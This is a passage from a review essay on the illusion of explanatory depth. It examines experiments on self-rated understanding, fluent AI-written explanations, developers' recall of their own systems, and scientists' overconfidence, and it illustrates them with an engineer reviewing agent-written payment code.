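|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 69 | 2.42 | – | 1.79 |
| Second | 106 | 1.93 | 1.77 | 1.63 |
| Fourth | 257 | 2.10 | – | 1.90 |

Participants in the second experiment gave lower ratings when the scientists' knowledge was a government secret than when it was open. Ratings seem to depend on whether people could get the knowledge, as well as on whether somebody has it. In the third experiment, with 244 people, Sloman and Rabb tested whether participants were bowing to social pressure, or were rating how understandable the phenomenon was instead of how well they understood it. The researchers described some phenomena as easy to understand and others as hard. These descriptions didn't change the effect, which counts against both possibilities.

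The effect is consistent but small. The difference was 0.63 points in the first experiment, 0.30 in the second and 0.20 in the fourth. The later figures are probably more reliable because the first experiment had the fewest participants. All the averages were close to the bottom of the scale, so participants mostly recognized that they didn't understand. Borrowed knowledge could add a little to a high self-rating, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it could produce one alone.

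Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) found a similar effect of searching the internet. According to Zeveney and Marsh's summary, people who had searched for explanations of some phenomena were more confident that they could explain other phenomena. The searches had taught them nothing about those other phenomena, so Fisher and colleagues concluded that people confuse knowledge in the world with knowledge in their own minds. Eliseev and Marsh (2023) revisited the effect in *Understanding Why Searching the Internet Inflates Confidence in Explanatory Ability*.

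The result looks like the reverse of what Meyers and colleagues found, which is that failing to explain a zipper makes people less confident that they understand snow. Finding a series of good explanations online may make people more confident about everything, even if they don't mistake what is online for what they know. Both findings suggest that people's ratings of their own understanding depend partly on how knowledgeable they feel at the time.

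Keil has offered a more charitable view, according to *Scaffolding informed consent*. In a sense people do know how zippers and flush toilets work, and their only mistake is thinking the knowledge is in their own heads rather than other people's. This mistake may be harmless for a homeowner, who can call a plumber when her toilet breaks.

If a colleague at the next desk wrote the payment component, an engineer who says "we understand this" is roughly right, and she can phone him if payments fail at night. If a coding agent wrote it and everyone on the team assumes that somebody else has studied it, there may be nobody to phone. Her feeling of understanding could be just as strong in both cases, because it depends on believing that somebody understands the component.

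She can still ask the agent and get an answer within seconds. The experiment with secret knowledge suggests that this easy access should make her more confident. Shiffrin and colleagues add that people may overestimate how much a source knows, or mistake its shallow explanation for a deep one.

### Explanations written by machines

People judge whether they have understood something partly by how easily they took it in. Psychologists call this feeling of ease "processing fluency." Fluency is often a useful signal. In research that Gaviria and Corredor cite, people spent longer on material that was hard to process, expected to remember less of it, and did remember less. But fluency misleads when a text is easy to read for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct or complete.

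In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) showed 149 physics learners one of two videos about force, which were about equally long and easy to follow. One was correct. The other taught two common misconceptions, that a moving object stores force and that it needs a force to keep moving at a constant speed. Learners who watched the incorrect video believed just as strongly that they had understood as those who watched the correct one, but they knew less correct physics and held more misconceptions.

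Both groups used the same scale, so they can be compared without converting ratings into test scores. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had expected the incorrect video to produce an even stronger belief, because its mistakes agree with everyday experience. It didn't, so a clear explanation with mistakes was about as convincing as a clear and correct one. Most of the learners knew little physics beforehand, whereas an experienced engineer might well notice an error in a summary of a payment system that a beginner would accept.

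Another study of videos, *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), reports a Dunning-Kruger pattern. Viewers in the lowest quarters by test score believed they had understood more than their scores justified, while those in the highest slightly underrated themselves. This pattern calls for caution because the researchers compared viewers' ratings of their understanding with their test scores by rescaling both to a maximum of 1, which doesn't make them comparable. Some people also land in the bottom quarter through bad luck on the test and others in the top through good luck, which would produce part of the pattern even if everyone judged themselves equally well.

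Chromik and colleagues (2021) studied the illusion in explainable AI, a field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable. They showed people without technical training how much each factor had raised or lowered an AI model's individual predictions, and looked at what these people came to believe about the model as a whole. Forty people took part in supervised sessions and another 107 online. Participants' sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it, much as it does with zippers. The explanations were figures in a spreadsheet-like display, very different from the fluent paragraphs that language models write now.

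Experiments from 2026 show that explanations written by a language model raise people's ratings of their own understanding. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants saw charts explaining an AI system's decisions, with or without a language model's written explanation. With the written explanation, they felt that they understood the decisions better, and they trusted the system more. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two ways of explaining why an AI system had judged a review to be fake. Participants found explanations written by a language model far more understandable than highlighted words (*d* = 1.29). However, these ratings would rise whether people understood more or only enjoyed the reading more.

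Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, also measured learning. They divided 85 participants among four versions of an AI assistant, which participants used to learn an academic concept and solve a logic puzzle. One version was a standard chat assistant. The other three required more effort: one gave hints, one asked users to compare different answers, and one offered what the researchers call future-self explanations. Participants with the standard assistant reported high understanding but learned the least. Those given hints learned the most, and those given future-self explanations rated their understanding most accurately.

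This experiment is the most direct evidence that a fluent assistant can leave people more confident than their learning justifies. But each of the four versions had only about 21 participants. Every group also used an AI assistant, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged their own understanding more accurately after reading a textbook.

*Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) suggests that students mistake fluency for understanding, and so give high ratings to features that spare them the effort they would have learned from. The argument draws on older research in which people preferred comfortable study methods to effective ones.

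In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, participants' ratings of explanations rose together with their performance. They answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system's answers. Some also saw a language model's explanation, some saw a human expert's, and others saw none. Those who saw the language model's explanations rated them most favourably and gave the most correct answers.

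But a person can get many correct answers by agreeing with an AI system that is usually right. Whether people correct the system's errors is a stricter test of understanding. Participants who saw only the AI system's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, and those who also saw an expert's explanation corrected 36.2%. Those who saw the language model's explanations corrected more than either group, so the explanations seem to have given them some real understanding. They still missed more than half of the errors, while agreeing with 89.2% of the correct answers.

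The engineer who reads an agent's summary of the payment component has an advantage over people watching a video, because she can check the summary against the code. If she uses the summary to decide which parts to check, its fluency will do little harm. The danger is greater if she stops reading because the summary was clear, since "failed payments are retried safely" is just as easy to read when it is false and the component charges a customer twice.

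## Whether a falling self-rating proves an illusion

Suppose the engineer at the online shop rates her understanding of the payment component as 6 out of 7. A colleague then asks her to write down, step by step, how it avoids charging a customer twice. She gets stuck on what happens when the bank's reply arrives late, and lowers her rating to 4. Most researchers who study the illusion would conclude from the drop that she had overestimated her understanding by about two points.

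This conclusion depends on three assumptions: that she chose 6 because she believed she understood the mechanism that well, that she lowered her rating to 4 because explaining the component showed her gaps in her knowledge of that component, and that the 4 is more accurate than the 6. Researchers have found reasons to doubt all three, but those reasons probably don't account for the whole drop.

### What people think the first question means

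Silk-Eglit and Kurtz argue that people rate their functional understanding before they explain a device and their mechanistic understanding afterwards. If so, the engineer's 6 before explaining and her 4 afterwards could both be correct, because she was rating a different kind of understanding each time.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz repeated Rozenblit and Keil's procedure with 83 students but varied the instruction for the first rating. Some students rated how well they generally understood 15 devices, as in the 2002 study, while others rated how deeply they understood the devices' physical and mechanical workings. All then explained a zipper and a manual air pump and answered a diagnostic question about each, such as how pulling the pump's handle causes air to enter the chamber.

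With the mechanical instruction, ratings fell less for both the zipper (*d* = 0.52) and the pump (*d* = 0.73). Silk-Eglit and Kurtz report that the illusion disappeared for the pump, but they tested only two devices. Nobody scored the explanations, so it is unknown whether the instruction made the earlier ratings more accurate.

Zemla and Corral lowered ratings without changing the question. In their experiment with photographs, ratings may have fallen because students saw parts they didn't recognize, so in a second experiment 381 undergraduates rated the same 41 devices without pictures. Alongside each device, one group judged whether an unrelated statement about a mechanism was true, for instance that scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Another group judged statements about function, such as that people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. A third group judged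 no statements.

The average rating was 4.84 for students who had been judging mechanisms, 5.10 for those judging functions, and 5.11 for those who only rated the devices. The last two figures are about equal, as they should be if people think about function unless prompted to do otherwise. However, Zemla and Corral caution against drawing much from the lack of a difference. The mechanism statements also lowered ratings by only about a quarter of a point. Those statements were harder, so some students may have given lower ratings because they felt less competent.

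Rozenblit and Keil had anticipated this objection, and their training with examples of shallow and deep explanations should have made the question clear. Zemla and Corral accept that someone who still rates her knowledge of function after such training is misjudging herself, since the question is no longer ambiguous. But Silk-Eglit and Kurtz used the same training examples, and their extra instruction still made a difference, so the training evidently doesn't make the question clear to everyone.

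Rozenblit and Keil's better reply was to ask people about natural phenomena, such as earthquakes and tides. Nobody designed these to do anything, so people can't confuse their function with their mechanism. Ratings still fell. They fell somewhat more for devices, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that confusing function with mechanism was a small factor in overconfidence about devices.

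An unplanned comparison between two experiments by Meyers and colleagues points the same way. In the first, they asked people how well they understood how six devices work. In the next, they used the same devices but told people, before both ratings, to consider whether they could state "precisely how each step causes the next step". Ratings of the device that people explained fell by 0.39 points in the first experiment and 0.36 in the second. The much more precise question hardly changed the drop, though the comparison is rough because the experiments used different groups of people.

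Misreading the question probably explains part of the drop in self-ratings, and perhaps most of it for some devices, but it can't explain the drop for earthquakes.

### Explaining a zipper and doubting a helicopter

Meyers and colleagues found that after people tried to explain one thing, their ratings of how well they understood other things also fell. If people lower their ratings because they have found gaps in their knowledge of a zipper, their ratings of helicopters should not change. In each of three experiments, people rated their understanding of six things, tried to explain one of them, and then rated all six again. The second and third experiments added a group who typed a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The table shows how far average ratings fell on the seven-point scale.

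| Experiment | People | The thing they explained | The five things they didn't explain | All six, after copying a text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices, brief instructions | 240 | 0.39 | 0.54 | – |
| Devices, precise instructions | 328 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Devices, natural phenomena and policies | 264 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of the others at least as much as their rating of the one they explained. In the first experiment, participants also judged how similar the devices were to each other. Similarity made no difference to the drop, although failing to explain a zipper gives someone more reason to doubt her understanding of a sewing machine than of a piano.

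The results in the column for copying a text are equally hard to reconcile with the usual interpretation. In the second experiment, copying taught people nothing about how well they understood zippers, yet their ratings fell about half as much as the explainers' did. In the third, ratings for the explained item fell only 0.06 points more than ratings after copying.

Wilson and Marsh (2024), in *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment*, repeated the test with Rozenblit and Keil's original training on how to use the scale, which Meyers and colleagues had left out. Their students rated 12 household devices, explained six of them, rating each again straight after explaining it, and then rated the other six again. Ratings fell for all the devices, and significantly further for those the students hadn't explained. But those devices always came last, and after struggling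 through six explanations in a row, the students might have rated anything lower.

*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* proposes that failing to explain something makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of it and also temporarily makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. If so, the engineer who got stuck on the late reply would have learned something about the payment component, but for a while she would also rate herself lower on the search component, which she hadn't thought about all day.

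The evidence for the specific effect comes from the quality of people's explanations. The thesis used ChatGPT to score the explanations, and compared those scores with how well people first thought they understood the thing they explained. The larger the gap, the further their rating fell, but only for the thing they had explained. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, because if someone carelessly chooses a 7 at the start, it enlarges both the gap and the fall.

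Wilson and Marsh's evidence avoids most of this problem. Two people independently counted the causal links in each explanation, which are places where one part acts on another, such as a user clamping down on a can opener's handles. Students whose explanations had fewer links lowered their ratings more for the devices they had explained, but the number of links did not predict how far ratings fell for the other devices. *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation* reports the same relation for explained devices in an earlier group of 51 students, whose average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54.

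People therefore seem to respond to how well their explanation went. But the coders in the earlier experiment counted links whether or not they were correct, so a student could have produced a long, confident chain of mistakes and kept her high self-rating.

The general effect is harder to interpret. Copying out a description of a bedroom is dull, but nobody fails at it, so it can't show whether people lose confidence from failing to explain something or from failing at any task. Zemla and Corral suggest giving people difficult maths problems and seeing whether their ratings of devices fall. If the ratings fell, much of the drop that researchers have attributed to people realising how little they understand zippers could be ordinary discouragement at doing badly.

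### Whether the later rating is the better one

People often give higher answers the first time they rate something subjective than they do later, even when nothing happens in between. Meyers and colleagues mention this "initial elevation bias" as one possible reason ratings fell after copying. Another is that people take a repeated question as a hint that something was wrong with their first answer. If a colleague asks the engineer how well she understands the component, and asks again ten minutes later, she may suppose her earlier answer sounded exaggerated.

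Neither possibility makes the later rating worse. It could be the more accurate one if the earlier rating was too high for reasons unrelated to mechanisms. But Meyers and colleagues also point out that the average of two guesses tends to be better than one guess, so the engineer's actual understanding may be closer to 5 than to 6 or 4.

Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find. Someone who has just written three vague sentences about a zipper and then sees the same six questions again can easily tell that her ratings are supposed to fall. Meyers and colleagues doubt that this explains their results. In their third experiment, people who explained a speedometer raised their rating of speedometers slightly and lowered their ratings of everything else, and people who explained snow did something similar. People following a hint to lower their ratings would presumably have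 lowered them all. The argument is reasonable, but about 119 people were divided among six topics, so only about 20 explained a speedometer, and a small rise in a group that size could be chance.

Uneven dropout may also have exaggerated the fall in self-ratings. More people finished the copying task than the explaining task (172 against 156 in the second experiment and 145 against 119 in the third), which suggests that some people gave up when they had to explain something. If those who persisted were unusually willing to question themselves, their ratings would have fallen more than most people's would. Meyers and colleagues reply that ratings fell less in the third experiment, even though more people seem to have given up.

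Regression to the mean is a less serious problem than it first appears, because it doesn't lower the average for a whole group. Suppose everyone's settled view of their own understanding is a 4, but on any occasion they are equally likely to choose 3, 4 or 5. The group will average 4 both times. But if a researcher looks only at people who first chose 5, their next ratings will average 4, and they will seem to have lost a point of confidence even though their settled view hasn't changed.

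Regression to the mean therefore creates a false drop only if researchers select people or items because their first ratings were high. Meyers and colleagues chose at random which item each person would explain, and Wilson and Marsh fixed their two sets of devices in advance, so regression can't explain their average results. It can mislead researchers when they compare the most confident participants with the least confident. Shiffrin and colleagues note that regression explains some of the Dunning-Kruger effect, though how much is disputed. A manager would be misled in the same way by asking only the engineers who rated themselves 7 to explain their components, then taking their lower second ratings as proof that the most confident engineers know the least.

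The most direct challenge to the later rating is that it may be an overcorrection. Wilson and Marsh's students lowered their ratings more for devices they hadn't explained than for those they had, which Wilson and Marsh suggest was overgeneralization. A student who fails to explain a zipper may also have been overconfident about printers, so her lower rating for printers could be more accurate, but only by luck. Without testing what she knows about printers, we can't tell whether she ended up with a better rating or overcorrected.

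The task between the two ratings can also affect the second one. In the experiment by Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, some students first listed things similar to a zipper, such as buttons and Velcro, and wrote about how they were alike and different. These students' ratings fell further than those of students who had only described what a zipper looks like, although the researchers had expected the listing task to improve explanations and so raise later ratings. The task made no reliable difference for the pump. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz suggest one possibility is that listing was harder and students rated their understanding lower because of that difficulty. Another is that listing gave them a better idea of how much there was to know, in which case a larger drop could accompany better understanding.

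Not all participants lower their ratings. In *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, 57% of students lowered their rating after explaining a car's ignition system and 4% raised it. After explaining a flush toilet, 39% lowered it and 31% raised it, and the average hardly changed. If we treat every fall as the result of an illusion, we must also conclude that the 31% had underestimated how well they understood toilets. Some of them probably had. Others may have written a wrong explanation that seemed right to them, like the people in Lawson's study who drew bicycles that couldn't be steered and left their ratings almost unchanged.

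### Rozenblit and Keil's controls

Most of these alternatives would lower ratings for any kind of knowledge, but Rozenblit and Keil found no drop for procedures, which counts against them. Meyers and colleagues add that merely giving a second rating did not lower ratings in the control groups of most earlier studies, though it did in their own.

Rozenblit and Keil also warned some participants in advance that they would have to explain what they were rating. These participants' ratings still fell, but less than those of participants who weren't warned. The smaller drop suggests that ratings fall partly because people first answer casually and then correct themselves when they realize someone will check, but this probably isn't the whole explanation. A 2016 study by Johnson, Murphy and Messer, which Wilson and Marsh describe, found that people also lower their ratings after merely thinking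 about how well they could explain something, though less than after writing an explanation.

The control with procedures has become harder to interpret since 2002. In the last experiment of *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, people rated common procedures along with other things, and the illusion vanished. The two-effects model doesn't obviously predict this, because people who fail to explain a mechanism should still notice the gaps in their knowledge of it. Meyers and colleagues describe an unpublished experiment by Roeder and Nelson with nearly the opposite result. People who explained how to boil an egg lowered their ratings of other things about as much as people who explained something harder.

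How far the self-rating for a zipper drops therefore seems to depend partly on the other items on the list, which is a flaw in the measure.

### Political policies and a failed sequel

The best-known application of the procedure is to politics, where researchers hoped that lowering people's sense of understanding would also change their opinions. In 2013, Fernbach, Rogers, Fox and Sloman reported in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* that after people tried to explain in detail how a policy works, they rated their understanding of it lower and took more moderate positions on it. Neither change occurred among people who listed reasons for their preferences. In a final experiment, explaining how a policy works also made people less inclined to donate to political groups.

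The comparison with listing reasons is useful because both groups wrote about the same policy and rated their understanding twice. But Zemla and Corral point out that the comparison can't rule out a change in what people thought they were rating. Someone who lists reasons for a carbon tax keeps thinking about what the tax is for, while someone who explains its mechanism starts thinking about how it would work.

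The claim about attitudes has not held up. FORRT's page tracking replications of *Political Extremism is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* lists two publications and records both as failed replications. In the first, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 people. Participants again reported less understanding after explaining how the policies work, but none of the key effects on political attitudes was statistically significant. The second is *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* by Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024).

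The political research reported two findings that people often cite as one: a fall in felt understanding and a shift toward more moderate attitudes. Only the first appeared again in a combined sample of more than a thousand people. That replication doesn't prove that the participants had been under an illusion, for the same reasons that apply to ratings of zippers. Nor does the failure to find more moderate attitudes show that the lower ratings were insincere. A person can admit that she doesn't know how a carbon tax would be collected and still support it just as strongly because she cares about the climate. Similarly, an engineer might admit that she understands a change less well than she thought and approve it anyway.

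### Which results need a test score

Some conclusions can be drawn from the ratings alone, because they are about the ratings. Trying to explain something lowers people's ratings of their understanding more than copying a text or listing features does. The drop is larger for mechanisms than for procedures. Ratings also depend on whether people have just been thinking about mechanisms or functions. Researchers established these results by comparing groups or kinds of knowledge on the same scale, so the results would hold even if nobody measured what the participants knew. They show that a single self-rating does not reliably predict how a person would rate her understanding an hour later.

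Showing that people overestimate their understanding requires a measure of what they know besides their own ratings. Lawson's bicycle drawings provide one, as do the judges' ratings of explanations in Körner and colleagues' study. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change* reports an international survey in which people said whether they could explain four concepts, then picked the accepted definition and the accepted explanation of each from three options. More than 70% said they could explain climate change, but only 41% chose correctly. More than 70% also said they could explain healthy nutrition, and at least 63% chose correctly. Choosing an explanation is easier than producing one, so the shortfall for climate change is good evidence of overconfidence. Two rounds of self-ratings alone could not have shown that people judged their understanding of nutrition much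 more accurately.

Showing that explaining makes people judge themselves more accurately also requires an outside score. A researcher would have to check whether the later ratings have better resolution than the earlier ones, or less bias if the ratings and scores share a scale. The counts of causal links are a step towards this, but a count that includes wrong links is not a comprehension test.

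Comparisons between groups have the greatest need for a separate test of understanding. Suppose the payments team's ratings fall by two points after they explain their component, and the search team's fall by half a point. The payments team may have understood less than they thought. They may also have had a harder component to explain, or been more willing to notice where their explanations failed, which might well make them the better team to call during an outage.

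## Experts, engineers and scientists judging their own fields

Most people in the experiments on zippers, bicycles and mental disorders had no special training in what they were explaining. An engineer who reviews a payment component has studied computing and works with software every day. This background might help her judge how well she understands the component, but it might also make her more confident simply because software is her subject.

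### Graduates and their degree subjects

In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people to judge how well they could explain various things, and then to explain them in full. People with more expertise were more confident beforehand, but were surprised by the limits of their understanding when they tried to explain.

The first experiment tested what Fisher and Keil call passive expertise, using topics with which people were generally familiar. Education seems to have helped here, since people with more of it judged their own knowledge accurately. The second experiment used topics related to people's own college majors, and the better-educated participants overestimated how well they could explain them.

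The third experiment suggests that forgetting is the reason, because people failed to recognize how much detailed information they had lost. A chemistry graduate, for example, may remember that she could once explain how a battery works, but not notice that she no longer can. She has no such memory of a subject she never studied, so she would not overestimate her understanding of it for this reason.

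These conclusions depend on how people's judgments changed after they explained something, so some of the doubts about falling self-ratings apply here too. But a general loss of confidence after a hard task doesn't easily explain why educated people judged their understanding of familiar topics more accurately than their understanding of their own subjects, unless the topics from their majors were harder to explain.

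A degree subject is also not the same as current work, since someone who majored in computer science may now sell houses. The American Federation of Teachers article *Do Students Remember What They Learn in School?* describes a study in which final-year MIT students took an exam much like one from their first-year mechanics course. Biology majors, who had little reason to use mechanics after the course, had lost about 55% of their ability to solve the problems. The article uses the study as an example of how people remember material better if they keep using it. If overconfidence comes from unnoticed forgetting, it should be weaker for whatever an engineer uses every week.

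Two results from earlier experiments fit this idea. Colombian students who had taken university courses on their country's history lowered their ratings less than other students, and Lawson's expert cyclists slightly raised theirs. Both groups' knowledge was probably fresher than that of graduates recalling their majors. But the three studies differ in many other ways, and none of them tested whether recent use makes people better judges.

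Forgetting can't explain overconfidence about code an engineer has never understood in detail, such as a component an agent wrote yesterday. But it could affect how well she thinks she understands the ideas behind the code. Suppose she learned ten years ago about database transactions, which let a program make several changes as a single unit. When she sees the word "transaction" in the agent's summary, she may assume she can still explain how a transaction stops two copies of the component from charging the same card.

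### Developers questioned about their own systems

Krüger and Hebig (2020), in *What Developers (Care to) Recall*, tested what developers knew about systems they had worked on themselves. They interviewed 17 experienced developers, five of whom worked full-time in industry, for one to two and a half hours each. Most of the systems were small. Eleven had fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and eight had only one active developer.

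Each developer rated, from 0 to 100%, how well they still knew the system as a whole, and gave separate ratings for its architecture and code. They repeated these ratings after each of three sets of questions. The first set was about the architecture, such as which file acts as the main controller. The second was about the system's history, such as who owns a file and when it last changed. The third was about the code, such as what a file is for and which parameters a method needs. The developers had to answer from memory. Afterwards, they and the interviewer checked the answers against the system.

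The 17 developers answered 80% of the questions correctly on average, and did better on what a file is for than on the details of individual methods. Eight lowered their rating of how well they knew the whole system, eight left it unchanged, and one raised it by 5 points. Krüger and Hebig report an average fall of 13.75 points, apparently among the eight who lowered their ratings. As the developers answered questions, their ratings moved further from their scores. The first ratings were above the scores about as often as below them, while most of the final ratings were below.

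Most research on the illusion instead assumes that the later rating is more accurate. But the developers weren't predicting their scores, so the comparison depends on how hard the questions were. If harder questions had lowered the average score to 65%, the later ratings might have looked more accurate. Krüger and Hebig caution that different questions could easily have led to different results.

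The questions also had little to do with mechanism. They covered facts, such as who owns a file, and function, such as what a file is for. An engineer could answer every question of this kind about the payment component without knowing what happens when the bank's reply arrives late.

Krüger and Hebig measured resolution with Kendall's tau, which compares pairs of people much as gamma does. Tau was 0.18 for the first ratings and 0.03 for the final ones. Leaving ties aside, the developer with the higher rating also had the higher score in about 59% of pairs at the start and 52% at the end. Neither result differs significantly from chance, but with only 17 people, the study could reliably detect only a strong relation. Eight developers said they had chosen their ratings by thinking about the system's structure, and four said they had relied on gut feeling.

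*What Data Scientists (care to) Recall*, a student thesis, repeated the interviews with 12 data scientists. Their ratings rose as they reflected on their systems. Both samples are too small to show which direction is typical, or whether the two professions differ.

Professionals' self-ratings also depend on how researchers ask the question. In *Towards a Theory of Software Development Expertise* (2018), developers rated their expertise in Java, and later rated it again using a model that describes stages of skill. Only the more experienced developers changed their ratings. The researchers had no data on what the developers actually knew, so the new ratings could have been either more accurate or less accurate.

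### A made-up score beside the code

Engineers often see someone else's assessment of code before they form their own. In *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters with 43 master's students in software engineering, who reported an average of nearly six years of Java experience.

The students read three short methods adapted from open-source libraries. For each of five inputs, they wrote down what the method should return according to its documentation and what it would actually return, knowing that the code might contain bugs. Wyrich and colleagues put a made-up "understandability" score next to the code, on a scale from 0 (very easy) to 10 (very hard). Twenty students saw a 4 beside every method, and the other 23 saw an 8.

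After working through each method, the students rated its difficulty on the same scale from 0 to 10. Their three ratings added up to an average of 15.4 among those who had seen a 4 and 20.8 among those who had seen an 8, a large difference (*d* = 1.29) equivalent to rating each method about 5 rather than 7. Yet both groups averaged 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combined speed and correctness.

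The students had just worked through the code themselves, which should have given them better evidence of its difficulty than a number on the screen. But they had some reason to trust the number, because Wyrich and colleagues had introduced it with an easy example marked 1 and a much harder one marked 9. Every group saw a score, so we can't tell whether the 4 made the code seem easier, the 8 made it seem harder, or both.

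The finding that comprehension didn't change is less certain than the finding that ratings did. The combined measure was

(correct answers ÷ 30) × (1 − time ÷ slowest student's time),

so the slowest student would score zero even with every answer right. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups also ran from *d* = −0.62 to 0.61, which leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction.

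The students rated the code rather than their own understanding, and an engineer may find code difficult but still understand it well. But the two judgments are similar enough that a review team might want to collect engineers' ratings before showing them a label such as "simple change". Wyrich and colleagues recommend that researchers control for such cues or stop using subjective ratings to measure how understandable code is.

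### Data scientists and charts of a model

Machine-learning models were hard to understand long before coding agents. Data scientists use interpretability tools to chart how much each factor contributes to a model's predictions. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the data scientists who build these models understand the charts.

Kaur and colleagues first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each received data from the 1994 US census, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and one of two interpretability tools. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, so the charts showed a sudden jump in predicted income at that age.

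The data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems on average, even though Kaur and colleagues gave credit for any expression of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average. One participant saw the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

These figures don't measure bias, because a person can understand a chart correctly and still overlook a fault in the data. The participants also showed some good judgment on the only question where their average confidence was below 5. It asked them to improve the model by studying 20 of its mistakes, and eight of the 11 recognized that they couldn't do this effectively with so few examples.

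Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. The participants answered four multiple-choice questions about what the charts showed, and those who were more confident in their understanding gave more correct answers. The correlation was 0.49, so confidence accounted for about 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 13% to 18% for bicycles in Lawson's study.

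However, only 1.9% to 5.6% of participants, depending on the type of chart, accurately described the axis that shows each factor's score. About half showed no understanding of it, and many of them thought the scores were the model's predictions. A manager could therefore use the confidence ratings to find someone who is good at reading the charts, but high ratings would be poor evidence that anyone on her team knew what the scores meant.

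Kaur and colleagues showed about half of the participants charts with the factors' names rearranged, so that the least important factors appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident than the others that the model was reasonable, but about as confident that the explanations were reasonable. People in all the groups generally considered the model ready for use.

Experience helped somewhat. People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were less willing to use the model. They were also less confident that the model was reasonable, although the correlation was weak (−0.27) and Kaur and colleagues had not planned this analysis. But one participant with four years of experience saw the rearranged charts and reported no "red flags".

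None of these studies asked practising engineers to predict their score on a test of how their own system works, explain the system step by step, predict again, and then take the test. Krüger and Hebig came closest, but they had 17 participants and asked few questions about mechanism. Fisher and Keil asked people about mechanisms and other phenomena they had studied, not about systems they were responsible for. How far the illusion affects engineers at work must therefore be inferred largely from studies of students, graduates and data scientists.

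### Scientists and their theories

The case that scientists have the illusion relies even more on inference. Ylikoski argues for it by analogy with the people in Keil's experiments, and presents the possible causes as testable hypotheses.

The analogy starts from the premise that scientists have the same minds as everyone else. They have special methods for checking evidence, but Ylikoski argues that they pay much less attention to checking explanations. Journals tell authors how to present data and methods, while the explanations in the discussion section are often vague. A scientist working on an open question also cannot look up an expert's account, as the participants could after explaining how a lock works.

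Scientists also depend on specialists whose work they aren't competent to judge, and who benefit from seeming to understand a lot. Scientists may therefore overestimate their field's understanding as well as their own, which adds to the problem of borrowed knowledge. When they choose which theory to work on, they are often guessing how much it will eventually explain, and nobody can check that yet.

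Ylikoski also lists seven specific ways to go wrong. Some involve the question a scientist is trying to answer. She may never ask why a familiar thing happens, or may collect facts about an event's history without establishing which of them explain it. Others involve the explanation itself, which may be circular, or may seem to explain a great deal because there is strong evidence that it is true.

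The last of the seven is the most relevant to engineering. Scientists often need years to master the mathematics of a theory, and may mistake understanding the theory for understanding the thing it describes. Drawing the right conclusions from a theory shows that a scientist understands the theory, but not that she understands the phenomenon. An engineer could make a similar mistake by studying an agent's design document for the payment component until she can answer any question about the design. If the code departs from the design, some of her answers will be wrong for the actual component.

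The analogy is imperfect because people in the laboratory explain a zipper without preparation, whereas scientists work on an explanation for years and face critics looking for gaps. Ylikoski also allows that some of the seven causes could make scientists underestimate their understanding. Making explanations more explicit should help in either case. One way is to rewrite an explanation as a logical argument, which reveals hidden assumptions, but explanations that are circular or rely on vague filler terms can still pass this test.

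In 2024, the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett extended the argument to scientists who use AI, warning of three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists who rely on AI tools believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they believe they are considering every testable hypothesis but consider only those the tools can test. In the illusion of objectivity, they believe the tools have no standpoint, or represent all standpoints, although the tools reflect their training data and their developers.

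This too is an argument rather than an experiment on working scientists. The experiments on borrowed knowledge and internet searches provide the closest support for the first illusion. One objection is that scientists have long relied on instruments and statistical software that they couldn't explain in detail, so the argument needs evidence that AI makes the problem worse. A similar objection applies to the second illusion, since any popular method draws attention to the questions it can answer. A tool that makes hypotheses easier to test could also lead scientists to test more kinds of them. The warning is still plausible, but the size of the problem is unknown.

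Shiffrin and colleagues make the broadest claim, that scientists most often believe they understand more than they do. They describe nine overlapping illusions. One is a scientist's belief that the best experts fully understand something even if the scientist doesn't, and another is the belief that a model that predicts well must have captured the cause. Their main example is linear regression, the method of fitting a straight line to data, which most scientists use and think they understand.

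This example includes Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The figures below are the average numbers of children in Canadian families in the 1970s.

| Language spoken at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

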